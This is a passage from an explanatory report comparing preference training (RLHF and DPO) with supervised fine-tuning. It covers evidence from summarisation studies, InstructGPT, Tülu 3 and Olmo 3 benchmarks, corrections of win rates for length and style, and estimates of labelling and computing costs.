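|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 examples | 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
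| 20,000 | 20,000 examples | 10,000 examples and 10,000 comparisons | RLHF clearly better |

At first, another example helped about as much as another comparison. After 10,000 examples, further examples helped much less, and comparisons became the better use of labellers' effort. Comparisons were also about three times as fast to collect, so judging the methods by labelling time would favour RLHF more.

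This result is better evidence for preference training than the 2020 win rates, because poor examples cannot explain it. It also supports part of the opposing view, since a developer with only a few thousand labels would have done about as well with examples alone. Both RLHF models had first learned from thousands of examples, so the experiment does not show how well training on comparisons would work without those examples. It covers only one model size and one kind of text, and a stronger base model might stop benefiting from examples at a different point.

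### Summaries of whole books

Summarising the passages was the first step towards summarising entire books. The books in the training set averaged more than 100,000 words, and the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time. Wu and colleagues therefore divided each book into sections and had the model summarise each one. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it had a single summary of the book. Its input at each step also included earlier summaries, which gave some context about what had already happened. Labellers could judge one step without reading the whole book.

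For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books published in 2020, too recent to be in the models' training text. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. Among models with 175 billion parameters, RLHF summaries got significantly higher ratings than SFT summaries. The difference was smaller among models with six billion. The RLHF models had also been trained on many more labels, so this test does not isolate the value of comparisons.

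The best RLHF summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* covers the 2008 election, the Affordable Care Act and the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. The best SFT summary introduces a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is or why she matters. But the RLHF summary leaves out Obama's early life, which the best human summary covers at length.

On average, even the best models' summaries were much worse than people's. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and just over 15% scored 5. Many read like a list of events. Dividing the book into sections caused some of the errors. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given too little of the chapter to make this clear, and it summarised the request as a marriage proposal. Comparisons of short sections could not fix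 such an error if labellers were shown no more of the book than the model was.

More feedback on the later steps did not help either. Models trained only on an early part of the process summarised whole books about as well as models trained on all of it, and the last large model was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggested several possible causes, including unreliable comparisons when the summaries being combined were poor, but could not determine which was responsible.

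### News summaries and their poor references

By 2022, general-purpose models could summarise news from an instruction alone. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared three systems on 200 recent articles from CNN and the BBC. One was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. BRIO was a specialist summariser trained on reference summaries of news articles. T0 had been fine-tuned on many tasks, including summarising news. Three people read each set of summaries and picked the best and worst by their own standards.

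| System | Best, CNN | Best, BBC | Worst, CNN | Worst, BBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 58% | 57% | 9% | 15% |
| BRIO | 36% | 20% | 24% | 56% |
| T0 | 8% | 30% | 67% | 29% |

The percentages show how often a majority chose each system, with ties allowed. GPT-3's summaries were the clear favourites, although they scored much lower than BRIO's on ROUGE. Their longer sentences may have helped. For BBC articles, GPT-3's sentences averaged about 28 words, compared with 20 for BRIO's.

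Readers still disagreed about individual articles. All three agreed that GPT-3's summary was the best for fewer than 30% of them. For more than 60% of CNN articles, at least one reader chose BRIO's summary as the best.

The specialist systems had learned from bad examples. The BBC dataset, for instance, uses each article's opening as the reference summary and removes it from the text the model sees. The opening may include facts that are missing from the rest of the article, so a model that imitates these references learns to add facts it has not read. When BRIO summarised complete BBC articles, about 30% of its first attempts were very poor, including one that was just an image credit. Goyal and colleagues replaced these summaries before the test. They believed a specialist trained on a large set of good summaries might beat GPT-3.

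In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) investigated why the general models did so well. They tested ten models, including three sizes of GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning. Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks written as instructions. Crowd workers marked each summary as faithful to the article or not, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. These are some of the results for CNN and *Daily Mail* articles.

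| Source of summary | Faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, instruction only | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, five examples in the prompt | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |
| Tuned GPT-3, about 350 million parameters, instruction only | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Tuned GPT-3, about 175 billion parameters, instruction only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| BRIO | 94% | 3.94 | 4.40 |
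| Reference summaries | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 |

A tuned model with about 350 million parameters outperformed an untuned one 500 times its size when both were given only an instruction. The untuned model often failed to follow the instruction or added irrelevant text. After summarising an article about a £140,000 handbag, it added the question "What is the main idea of the article?" It also wrongly described the bag as the most expensive in the world.

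Five examples in the prompt removed most of this gap, which supports the view that a good prompt can provide much of the benefit of tuning. But the examples have to be good. Workers judged only 37% of the BBC reference summaries faithful, and when the researchers put five of them in the prompt, the share of faithful summaries from the largest tuned model fell from 97% to 77%.

To get better human summaries to compare models against, Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles. Readers rated the best model about equal to the writers overall, but individual readers consistently favoured one or the other. The writers paraphrased more than the model, which copied more from the articles.

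The two news studies show that tuning models to follow instructions helps, and that poor reference summaries make both specialist models and human writers look worse than they are. Neither study shows that a summariser needs preference training, because Goyal and colleagues did not know exactly how OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002, and Zhang and colleagues used the term "instruction tuning" for both SFT and reinforcement learning.

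### Errors in recent summarisers

Preference training has not made summaries reliable. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found that chatbots often describe results more broadly than the original papers do. For example, a chatbot might summarise "the drug lowered blood pressure in the patients studied" as "the drug lowers blood pressure". Every word of the summary may come from the paper, but the reader will think the finding applies to more people than the researchers tested.

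Apple suspended its automatic summaries of news notifications in January 2025 after some of them misstated the headlines. A notification summary must combine several stories in a few words, and many people read it without opening the articles, so they are unlikely to notice a mistake.

Neither case compares training methods, because Peters and Chin-Yee tested finished chatbots and Apple withdrew a finished product. Labellers may have rewarded broad, confident claims during preference training, but a model could also learn to overgeneralise from the many news reports and press releases in its original training text.

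Researchers could separate these causes by comparing the SFT and DPO versions of a model such as Tülu 3 70B. They could have readers check both versions' summaries of the same papers against the originals to see whether preference training had made overgeneralisation more or less common.

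## Do people prefer preference-trained chatbots?

When OpenAI tested InstructGPT in 2022, people clearly preferred it to a version of the same model trained only on example answers. InstructGPT is far weaker than current chatbots, so its results are mainly of historical interest. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, two later families of open models, include the model from each stage of training, so readers can see what preference training added after much more training on example answers than InstructGPT had. In their chat tests, however, a language model rather than people judged the answers.

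### InstructGPT and its rivals

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 in three setups: with the customer's request alone, with a carefully written prompt containing examples, and after SFT on the labellers' example answers. To find a good prompt, two researchers each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and put forward their two best attempts. The team chose the prompt that gave GPT-3 the highest reward model scores.

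The test requests came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. In a similar set of prompts, 45.6% were requests for a piece of writing, 12.4% were open questions and 11.2% were requests for ideas. Only 8.4% were chat and 4.2% were requests for summaries, so the results are mostly about following written requests, not holding a conversation.

The judges were the contractors who had supplied the training data, which could have favoured InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group from the same agencies, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. Labellers put helpfulness first during training, but had to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final test.

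The requests may also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The results were similar for requests that customers had sent to GPT-3, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. In both cases, the judges had only the request itself to work out what the customer had wanted.

Labellers preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The next table shows how often they chose the largest InstructGPT model over other models of the same size. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, written as instructions.

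| Rival | InstructGPT's win rate | Implied difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% | 1.32 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' examples | 73% | 1.01 |
| GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt | 71% | 0.90 |

### How much a prompt or examples deliver

The last column of the table shows each win rate as a difference in score, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula. InstructGPT led plain GPT-3 by 1.73 and GPT-3 with a good prompt by 0.90, so the prompt narrowed the gap by 0.83, or about half. SFT narrowed it by 0.72, or about 40%. By this rough estimate, RLHF accounted for the remainder after SFT, which is more than half of the improvement over plain GPT-3.

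These shares are approximate. In them, the prompt is slightly ahead of SFT, but labellers ranked SFT higher when Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with the SFT version. The margin of error on the 71% is four percentage points, which is enough to explain the difference. The formula also fits some of the results poorly. The FLAN model won 29.8% of its comparisons with the SFT model, and InstructGPT won 73.4%. Given those figures, the formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it did so only 78%.

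Labellers preferred the SFT model, trained on roughly 13,000 prompts, to both rivals trained on public tasks, even though each rival had learned from about a million examples. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or ideas. This supports the claim that a small set of suitable examples can be more useful than a large set of unsuitable ones. The SFT model was still well behind InstructGPT, however.

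OpenAI might have narrowed that gap by paying for more examples. InstructGPT's training used rankings for about 33,000 prompts in addition to the examples, so the test compares adding RLHF with adding nothing, rather than with spending the same labelling effort on more examples. The experiment on book passages made that fairer test, and found that after about 10,000 examples, labellers' effort was better spent comparing outputs than writing more examples.

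OpenAI announced the InstructGPT models in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), and described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis. OpenAI still thought the change valuable enough to make InstructGPT the default model for its API customers.

### What the labellers were getting

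Labellers chose between outputs and also answered specific questions about each one. InstructGPT was more likely than GPT-3 to attempt the right task, to obey explicit limits such as "two paragraphs or less" and to write appropriately for a customer assistant. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks that depended on a supplied text, such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

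This last improvement came from SFT, not RLHF. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* reports rates of invented information of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% after SFT and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure is a little lower than the one in the paper, but on either figure the SFT models invented information less than half as often as the RLHF models. The difference is larger than one reader of Goldberg's note suggested when he called it small and limited to the largest model.

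The SFT models may have invented less because they said less, since a shorter summary has less room for invented facts. In a separate test of offensive language, labellers found the SFT models' answers the least toxic but also the least coherent and the least preferred, which led Ouyang and colleagues to suspect that these answers were very short or broken. Nobody measured whether this explains the difference in invented information.

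The same pattern appears in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The figures below are for the models with 175 billion parameters.

| Model | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| SFT | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| InstructGPT | 71.2% | 68.9% |

SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all the additional true answers were uninformative. After RLHF, the model usually gave an answer that was both true and informative. The result depended on model size, and the smallest InstructGPT model was slightly less truthful than GPT-3.

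The labellers' instructions may also have made InstructGPT hedge more than users might want. One prompt asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer included the claim that a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved, and only then said that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspected that the reward model had learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious. They chose this example to show the fault, so it does not indicate how common the fault was.

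### What preference training added to Tülu 3

InstructGPT had a fairly small amount of SFT before preference training, which left plenty of room for improvement. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO only after SFT on nearly a million examples. Its comparisons included answers from the SFT model and from other models. A language model judged the answers, so any improvement shows the value of comparisons but not of human labellers.

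They report results for models built on three sizes of Llama 3.1. In the table, each arrow goes from the score after SFT to the score after DPO.

| Test | What it measures | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Chat answers, judged by a language model | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
| IFEval | Obeying exact instructions | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
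| MATH | Competition mathematics | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming problems | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
| PopQA | Recall of facts | 29.3 → 29.3 | 48.6 → 46.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

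AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The score is a win rate, adjusted for answer length. DPO raised this score by 19 to 23 points at every model size, even though the models had already learned from nearly a million examples.

The effect on other abilities was much smaller and shrank as the models grew. Across nine other tests, three of which are not in the table, DPO raised the average score by 2.0 points for the smallest model, 1.2 for the middle one and 0.3 for the largest. About nine-tenths of the largest model's total improvement therefore came from the chat test. Three models are too few to firmly establish this trend, but it suggests that a strong base model given plenty of good examples improves mainly in conversation quality.

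Preference training did not improve PopQA scores at any model size. This fits the view that a model gets its facts from its original training text, and that comparisons between answers cannot supply facts it lacks. Safety scores fell at every size, though from a high starting point.

The final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, hardly changed the chat scores of the two smaller models and added 1.6 points for the largest. It helped most clearly in mathematics, where the largest model's score on MATH rose from 59.9 to 67.3, more than making up for the drop from DPO. Comparisons and checkable answers improved different things, as expected from the argument about what each reward can measure.

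### Olmo 3 and the use of worse answers

Olmo 3 Think is a reasoning model, which writes out its thoughts before answering. Developers of such models had mostly left out preference training because they saw it as a way to adjust a model's manner rather than improve its ability. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe using it to improve the model's ability.

After SFT, further training to imitate the answers of Qwen 3 32B, a strong reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made Ettinger and colleagues' model worse. So they paired each of those answers with one from a much weaker Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and trained on the pairs with DPO. They assumed that the stronger model's answer was better, without having a person or language model judge the pairs.

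This improved the 32-billion-parameter model on 14 of 17 measures. The answers had been harmful as examples to copy, but they were useful as the better half of a comparison because the model could learn from each pair which differences separate good reasoning from poor. The result supports training on comparisons over imitation, but these comparisons do not reflect anyone's preferences.

The table shows the same model through the later stages. Olmo 3.0 is the finished version after a shorter period of reinforcement learning, and Olmo 3.1 is the finished version after a longer one. The reinforcement learning used mostly verifiable rewards, along with some scores from a language model.

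| Test | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3.0 | Olmo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

DPO greatly improved scores for programming and chat but did not improve the MMLU score. It also lowered the score for following exact instructions, which it had raised in Tülu 3. The preference pairs may explain the drop, because Ettinger and colleagues chose them for a difference in reasoning. A weak model can sometimes keep to a three-paragraph limit when a strong one does not, and the training would then have rewarded the answer that broke the limit.

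The chat score rose by 9.5 points after DPO, then fell during reinforcement learning until Olmo 3.1 was back to its score after SFT. Repeated runs of this test typically vary by only about 1.2 points, so these changes are unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same period, the model became much better at mathematics and at following instructions. Developers can evidently lose the benefit of preference training by then training for something else. According to Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, the Olmo team had versions that scored higher on chat tests but chose one that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning.

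Even before DPO, Olmo 3's chat score was well above the 51.4 of the finished Tülu 3 405B. This is weaker evidence than it looks that good examples are enough, because other chatbots had written the example answers. They included DeepSeek R1, whose own training ended with reward models fitted to preferences, so Olmo 3 could have picked up a style that people like from those answers. Olmo 3 also had the advantage of reasoning before it answered, and the two teams ran their tests with different settings, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

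### Longer answers and tidier ones

A model can have a high win rate because its answers are better, or only because they are longer and more neatly laid out. In Lambert's comparison of two Tülu 3 70B answers about RLHF, for example, the SFT version is about 290 words of plain prose, while the DPO version is about 550 words and uses a numbered list.

Much of the extra length in the DPO answer adds little. Its list of challenges, for example, has separate items for points that the SFT answer makes in half a sentence. But the DPO answer also explains the central idea of RLHF, that a system can compare pairs of actions and work out a reward function from people's choices. The SFT answer only mentions "preferences between actions" in a list of kinds of feedback. Someone who wanted to understand RLHF would therefore have a reason besides layout to prefer the DPO answer.

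The answer grew this much even though Lambert and colleagues used a form of DPO designed to limit the effect of length. The ordinary DPO loss adds up the changes in log-probability over a whole answer. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the total rises by about 5 for an answer of 500 tokens but only by about 1 for an answer of 100, so long answers have more influence. Length-normalised DPO divides each total by the number of tokens, which makes the two changes equal. This removes the effect of length that comes from the formula, but it cannot remove a preference for length in the comparisons themselves.

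Lambert thinks the preference is real. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers to their own questions, show that the average user often prefers a long, complete answer to a terse one. Long answers can also seem more thorough or trustworthy to someone reading quickly. Preference training follows the average of many judgements, so it tends to lengthen answers even for users who prefer short ones.

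### Correcting win rates for length and style

A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. Stiennon and colleagues used the same principle to correct for length when comparing summaries.

Suppose a chatbot's answers are twice as long as its rival's and win 70% of comparisons. Suppose also that when two answers are equally good but one is twice as long, the judge picks the longer one 60% of the time. A 70% win rate corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Length accounts for $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, of that. The remaining 0.44 corresponds to a win rate of 61%, so the chatbot is still ahead, but by about half as much.

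A style-controlled score also includes terms for features such as headings, lists and bold type. If the chatbot's formatting alone would win 55% of comparisons, it accounts for another 0.20 of the difference. Removing that leaves a difference of 0.24, or a win rate of 56%.

The gains of 19 to 23 points in Tülu 3 and 9.5 points in Olmo 3 are length-controlled, so greater length alone is unlikely to explain them. But AlpacaEval does not correct for formatting, so some of these gains may come from layout. The DPO answer about RLHF, for example, would lose credit for its extra 260 words but not for its numbered list. For the Reddit summaries of 2020, where formatting hardly mattered, length accounted for about a third of the larger RLHF model's lead over SFT.

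Corrections for length and style can also be too large. The passage on comparing pairs of actions made the DPO answer both longer and more useful, but a formula that treats length as irrelevant to quality cannot distinguish such a passage from padding. If better answers tend to be longer because they contain more of what the user needs, the corrected win rate will understate how much people prefer them. Correcting for style can similarly undervalue a numbered list that makes instructions easier to follow. An uncorrected win rate is therefore probably too high an estimate, and a style-controlled one may be too low.

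### When people are the judges

Automatic tests that use a language model as judge have sometimes been badly wrong about what users like. In 2024, developers reported that preference training had raised several small models above GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert says these models did not do as well in real use, and that large gains on such tests often came with much smaller gains on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 scores could be inflated in the same way, though both teams also tested a wide range of other abilities.

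Lambert gives Starling Beta, released in March 2024, as an example of preference training that did please people. Its developers took OpenChat, an existing chatbot from another organisation, fitted a reward model to rankings of answers and trained the chatbot against it with PPO. The new model rose ten places on Chatbot Arena. Its answers were longer on average, but Lambert thinks the extra length helped readers. This is good evidence that preference training can improve a chatbot that already follows instructions, although a change in rank does not show how often people preferred the new answers.

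People also value qualities that tests of ability don't measure. The chat versions of Llama 3 did extremely well on Chatbot Arena, and Lambert says researchers generally attribute this to their personality, which was more succinct and clever than that of other models at the time.

Developers whose product needs short answers can choose comparisons that favour them. Ettinger and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without first writing out its reasoning. They adjusted answer lengths in its preference data to encourage concise replies, and report that the model stayed brief through the reinforcement learning that followed.

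## What preference training costs in labels, computing and engineering

Preference training costs much less than making a base model, but much more than writing a prompt. InstructGPT's supervised and reinforcement learning stages together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. But a developer also has to buy human comparisons of the model's outputs, or find a substitute for them, and needs engineers who can spot and fix problems during training. For a company that wants a single chatbot or summariser, the comparisons and engineers are likely to cost more than the computing.

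### The price of a comparison

On the podcast Latent Space, Lambert said that the cost of a human comparison grows roughly in line with the time it takes, so every extra button on the labeller's form adds to the cost. OpenAI's form for InstructGPT had about a dozen questions on each output. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had only one labeller judge most comparisons.

In *The Economics of Alignment*, Sarr (2025) uses a price of $0.30 for a simple choice by a non-expert and $0.67 for one that needs more care. The $0.67 comes from Lee and colleagues at Google, who worked with short summaries and dialogues. Sarr gives $5 to $50 for subject experts and $100 or more for rare specialists. A host of Latent Space put a human judgement at $10 and one from an OpenAI model at a tenth of a cent, but he said this in conversation and showed no calculation.

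Sarr calculates that AI feedback costs 2.6 cents per comparison. His example is a Meta project in which a model with 70 billion parameters wrote new prompts, answered each one four times and scored its own answers. This produced 10,906 pairs at an estimated cost of $280. But $136 of that was for SFT and DPO, which a developer using human labels would also need. The labelling itself cost about $144, or 1.3 cents a pair.

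Small commercial models have since made AI labels even cheaper. The software developer Simon Willison lists the 2026 prices of GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's small models, as $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.50 per million tokens of output. Judging a pair of summaries might take 1,000 tokens of input and 100 of output. At those prices, judging a million pairs twice each, once in each order, would cost about $300. Adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning to each judgment would raise the total to about $2,300. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the summaries, and a model this small may not judge them well enough.

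| Who or what compares | Price per comparison | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small commercial model, 2026 | $0.0003 to $0.002 | Calculation from list prices in Willison |
| Meta's model with 70 billion parameters | $0.013 to $0.026 | Sarr, without and with training |
| Person without special knowledge | $0.30 to $0.67 | Sarr |
| Person, as a round figure | $10 | Host of Latent Space |
| Expert in a subject | $5 to $50 | Sarr |
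| Rare specialist | $100 or more | Sarr |

Some comparisons need no judge. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lower-case letters, then asking again without that condition. The developer pairs both answers with the first request and marks the lower-case one as better, and a program can check that it is in lower case. A company with many users can also show them two answers and record which they pick, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT. These labels are nearly free, but two answers from similar models may differ so little that the user's choice carries hardly any information.

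Experts' pay gives some idea of why their labels cost so much. In *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend who, while at university, corrected mathematical reasoning for Outlier, a subsidiary of the labelling company Scale AI. The advertised rate was $50 an hour, or $80 for people with doctorates, but half of his tasks involved reviewing other people's questions, which paid $25 an hour. He earned nothing for two hours of onboarding, or for any question the model solved too quickly.

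This is one person's account, and the friend was correcting reasoning rather than comparing answers. Still, if an expert paid $50 an hour needs 15 minutes to judge two long answers, the pay is $12.50, which is within Sarr's range before the labelling company adds its charge.

### How much Meta paid for Llama 2's comparisons

Meta collected more than a million human comparisons for Llama 2, released in July 2023, but did not publish their cost. Public estimates range from under $1 million to $6–8 million, and a withdrawn estimate of more than $20 million still circulates.

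The higher estimates all come from Lambert. In *llama 2 from meta*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects at the time of the release, he put the cost at about $25 million in the summary and $20 million further down, assuming Meta had paid roughly the market rate. He soon struck out the $20 million and wrote "$8million+" beside it, but left the $25 million in place. Lambert was also a guest on Latent Space's *Llama 2*, a podcast episode from the same week that still puts annotation at about $20 million.

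Lambert had mistakenly applied the price of a whole conversation to every turn, as he explained in Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, where he also guessed that the entire project had cost $20–45 million. A labeller's conversation with the model had about four turns, each of which produced a comparison. He described the error as a factor of two in the first post, but later said on Latent Space that it was a factor of four and gave $6–8 million as a safe estimate, "if not more". Dividing the $20–30 million that the host remembered by four gives $5–7.5 million.

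Sarr gives the lower estimate, $300,000 to $670,000, by multiplying a million comparisons by his prices of $0.30 and $0.67. This leaves out project management, quality control and the labelling platform's fees, which he says can double or triple the cost. Tripling the higher figure gives about $2 million.

Lambert and Sarr therefore disagree mainly about the price of one comparison. Lambert's total implies about $4 to $8 each, depending on whether Meta collected a million or the 1.5 million he mentioned. His price seems more realistic for this job, because Meta's labellers worked through conversations, recorded how much better the chosen answer was and noted which answers were safe. Sarr's higher price comes from shorter tasks. But Lambert did not publish the market rate he used, so nobody outside Meta can check his total.

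Whether the labels cost more than pretraining the largest Llama 2 model depends on which estimate is used. Pretraining took 1.72 million GPU-hours, or about $4.3 million at Sarr's price of $2.50 an hour. The comparisons cost 7% to 16% as much as that on Sarr's estimate, and 1.4 to 1.9 times as much on Lambert's.

### Contracts and wasted data

A developer without its own labellers buys comparisons from a company such as Scale AI. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a fairly small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with new data arriving weekly. The buyer uses the first batches to correct the instructions and throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

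This schedule assumes that the buyer can already train on comparisons and measure the result. A team doing this for the first time may still be fixing its software when the last batches arrive, and the labellers will have spent those weeks judging outputs from a model the team does not trust. The team may not be able to delay the work, because labelling companies plan their workforce weeks or months ahead. These companies also favour large or famous customers, and Lambert says some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

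Comparisons also become less useful as the model improves. By the time a fifth batch arrives, the first compares outputs the model no longer produces. Lambert guessed on the Latent Space podcast that only 20–40% of Meta's Llama 2 comparisons would be very useful to other developers. He thinks large developers probably waste millions of dollars on data they never use to train a finished model. Example answers stay useful for longer because developers can use them to train any new base model.

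Many new teams respond by using AI feedback or someone else's published reward model. They have few human preference datasets to use instead. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it. Developers generally keep this data private, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent exception.

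### Labelling and computing across the industry

Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They divided the total revenue of major labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, by the cost of computing for leading models released that year: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

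The two totals cover different work. The labelling total includes everything the companies sold, to any customer and for any model, released or not. The computing total includes only the final training run of each model, leaving out failed runs, experiments and the cost of building data centres. As Lambert pointed out about Llama 2, developers carry out tens or hundreds of runs for each one they report. If experiments and failures made the true computing bill 3.1 times as large, the two totals would be equal.

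The estimate also covers more than preference training, because the companies sell example answers, test questions and problems whose solutions can be checked. Zhu and Kang's case studies concern reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. For MiniMax-M1, a Chinese reasoning model, they compare $500,000 for computing with $14 million for data, but the data figure assumes that human labelling would cost $100 for each of about 140,000 training problems.

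Spending on checkable problems has grown since then. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a report by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the leading laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026. A single high-quality software engineering task for reinforcement learning can now cost more than $10,000. Unlike a choice between two summaries, such a task includes the software to run it and the tests to mark it, and a model can attempt it many times.

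### Computing for the first RLHF models

Researchers often measure large training runs in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a computer that performs $10^{15}$ calculations a second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ calculations. The table gives the figures that Ouyang and colleagues report for models with 175 billion parameters. The dollar costs are rough conversions based on Sarr's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour and the speed he calculates for Meta's GPUs, about 136 trillion calculations a second.

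| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base model | 3,640 | $1.6 million |
| InstructGPT, supervised stage | 4.9 | $2,200 |
| InstructGPT, PPO stage | 60 | $27,000 |

PPO took 12 times as much computing as SFT, but the two stages together took only 1.8% as much as training GPT-3. These figures leave out trial runs and the training of the reward model. Even so, the labels probably cost more than the computing. OpenAI collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts, and even at $1 per ranking, these would have cost more than the computing for PPO.

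The balance was similar for the 2020 summariser. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to train their larger model with reinforcement learning, which would cost about $19,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. Their 64,832 comparisons would have cost about $43,000 at $0.67 each, excluding the time researchers spent training the labellers.

### Why PPO needs more computing than SFT

In SFT, the example answer already exists, so the GPU can process all its tokens at once. In PPO, the model has to write the answer first. It does this one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it, and this leaves much of the GPU's capacity idle.

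Three other models then process the finished answer. The reward model scores it, and the original SFT model supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty. The third model, the value function, predicts the final score from each unfinished version of the answer. PPO compares these predictions with the actual result to work out which tokens made the answer better or worse than expected. The value function also has to be trained, so PPO trains two models at once.

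By a common rule of thumb, running a model on one token takes two calculations per parameter, and working out the corrections to its weights takes four more, so SFT takes six. If all four models in PPO are the same size, writing a token takes two calculations per parameter, running the SFT model and the reward model on it takes two each, and training the language model and the value function takes six each. The total is 18, three times as much as SFT, not counting the time GPUs sit idle.

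OpenAI reduced this by using a reward model and a value function with only six billion parameters each. For the 175-billion-parameter language model, that lowers the rule's estimate from 18 calculations to about ten. The supervised stage went through about 13,000 examples 16 times, or 208,000 answers, compared with 256,000 for PPO. If the answers were of similar length, PPO should have needed about twice as much computing as SFT, rather than 12 times as much. Much of the difference probably came from the continued training on web text, which is included in the 60 petaflop/s-days, so reinforcement learning alone would have needed considerably less computing than that.

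### Memory for a model with 70 billion parameters

Memory is often a harder limit than computing time, because training cannot start until all the models fit. A typical set-up uses two bytes to store each weight of a model in training and another two for the correction to that weight. Adam, the usual algorithm for applying corrections, also keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages, at four bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per weight, or 1.12 terabytes (TB) for a model with 70 billion weights. A model of the same size that runs without learning needs only its weights, which take up 0.14 TB.

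PPO with four models of this size needs $2 \times 1.12 + 2 \times 0.14 = 2.52$ TB.

| Method | Models in training | Other models | Memory | GPUs with 80 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Language model | None | 1.12 TB | 14 |
| DPO | Language model | SFT model | 1.26 TB | 16 |
| PPO, all models the same size | Language model, value function | SFT model, reward model | 2.52 TB | 32 |
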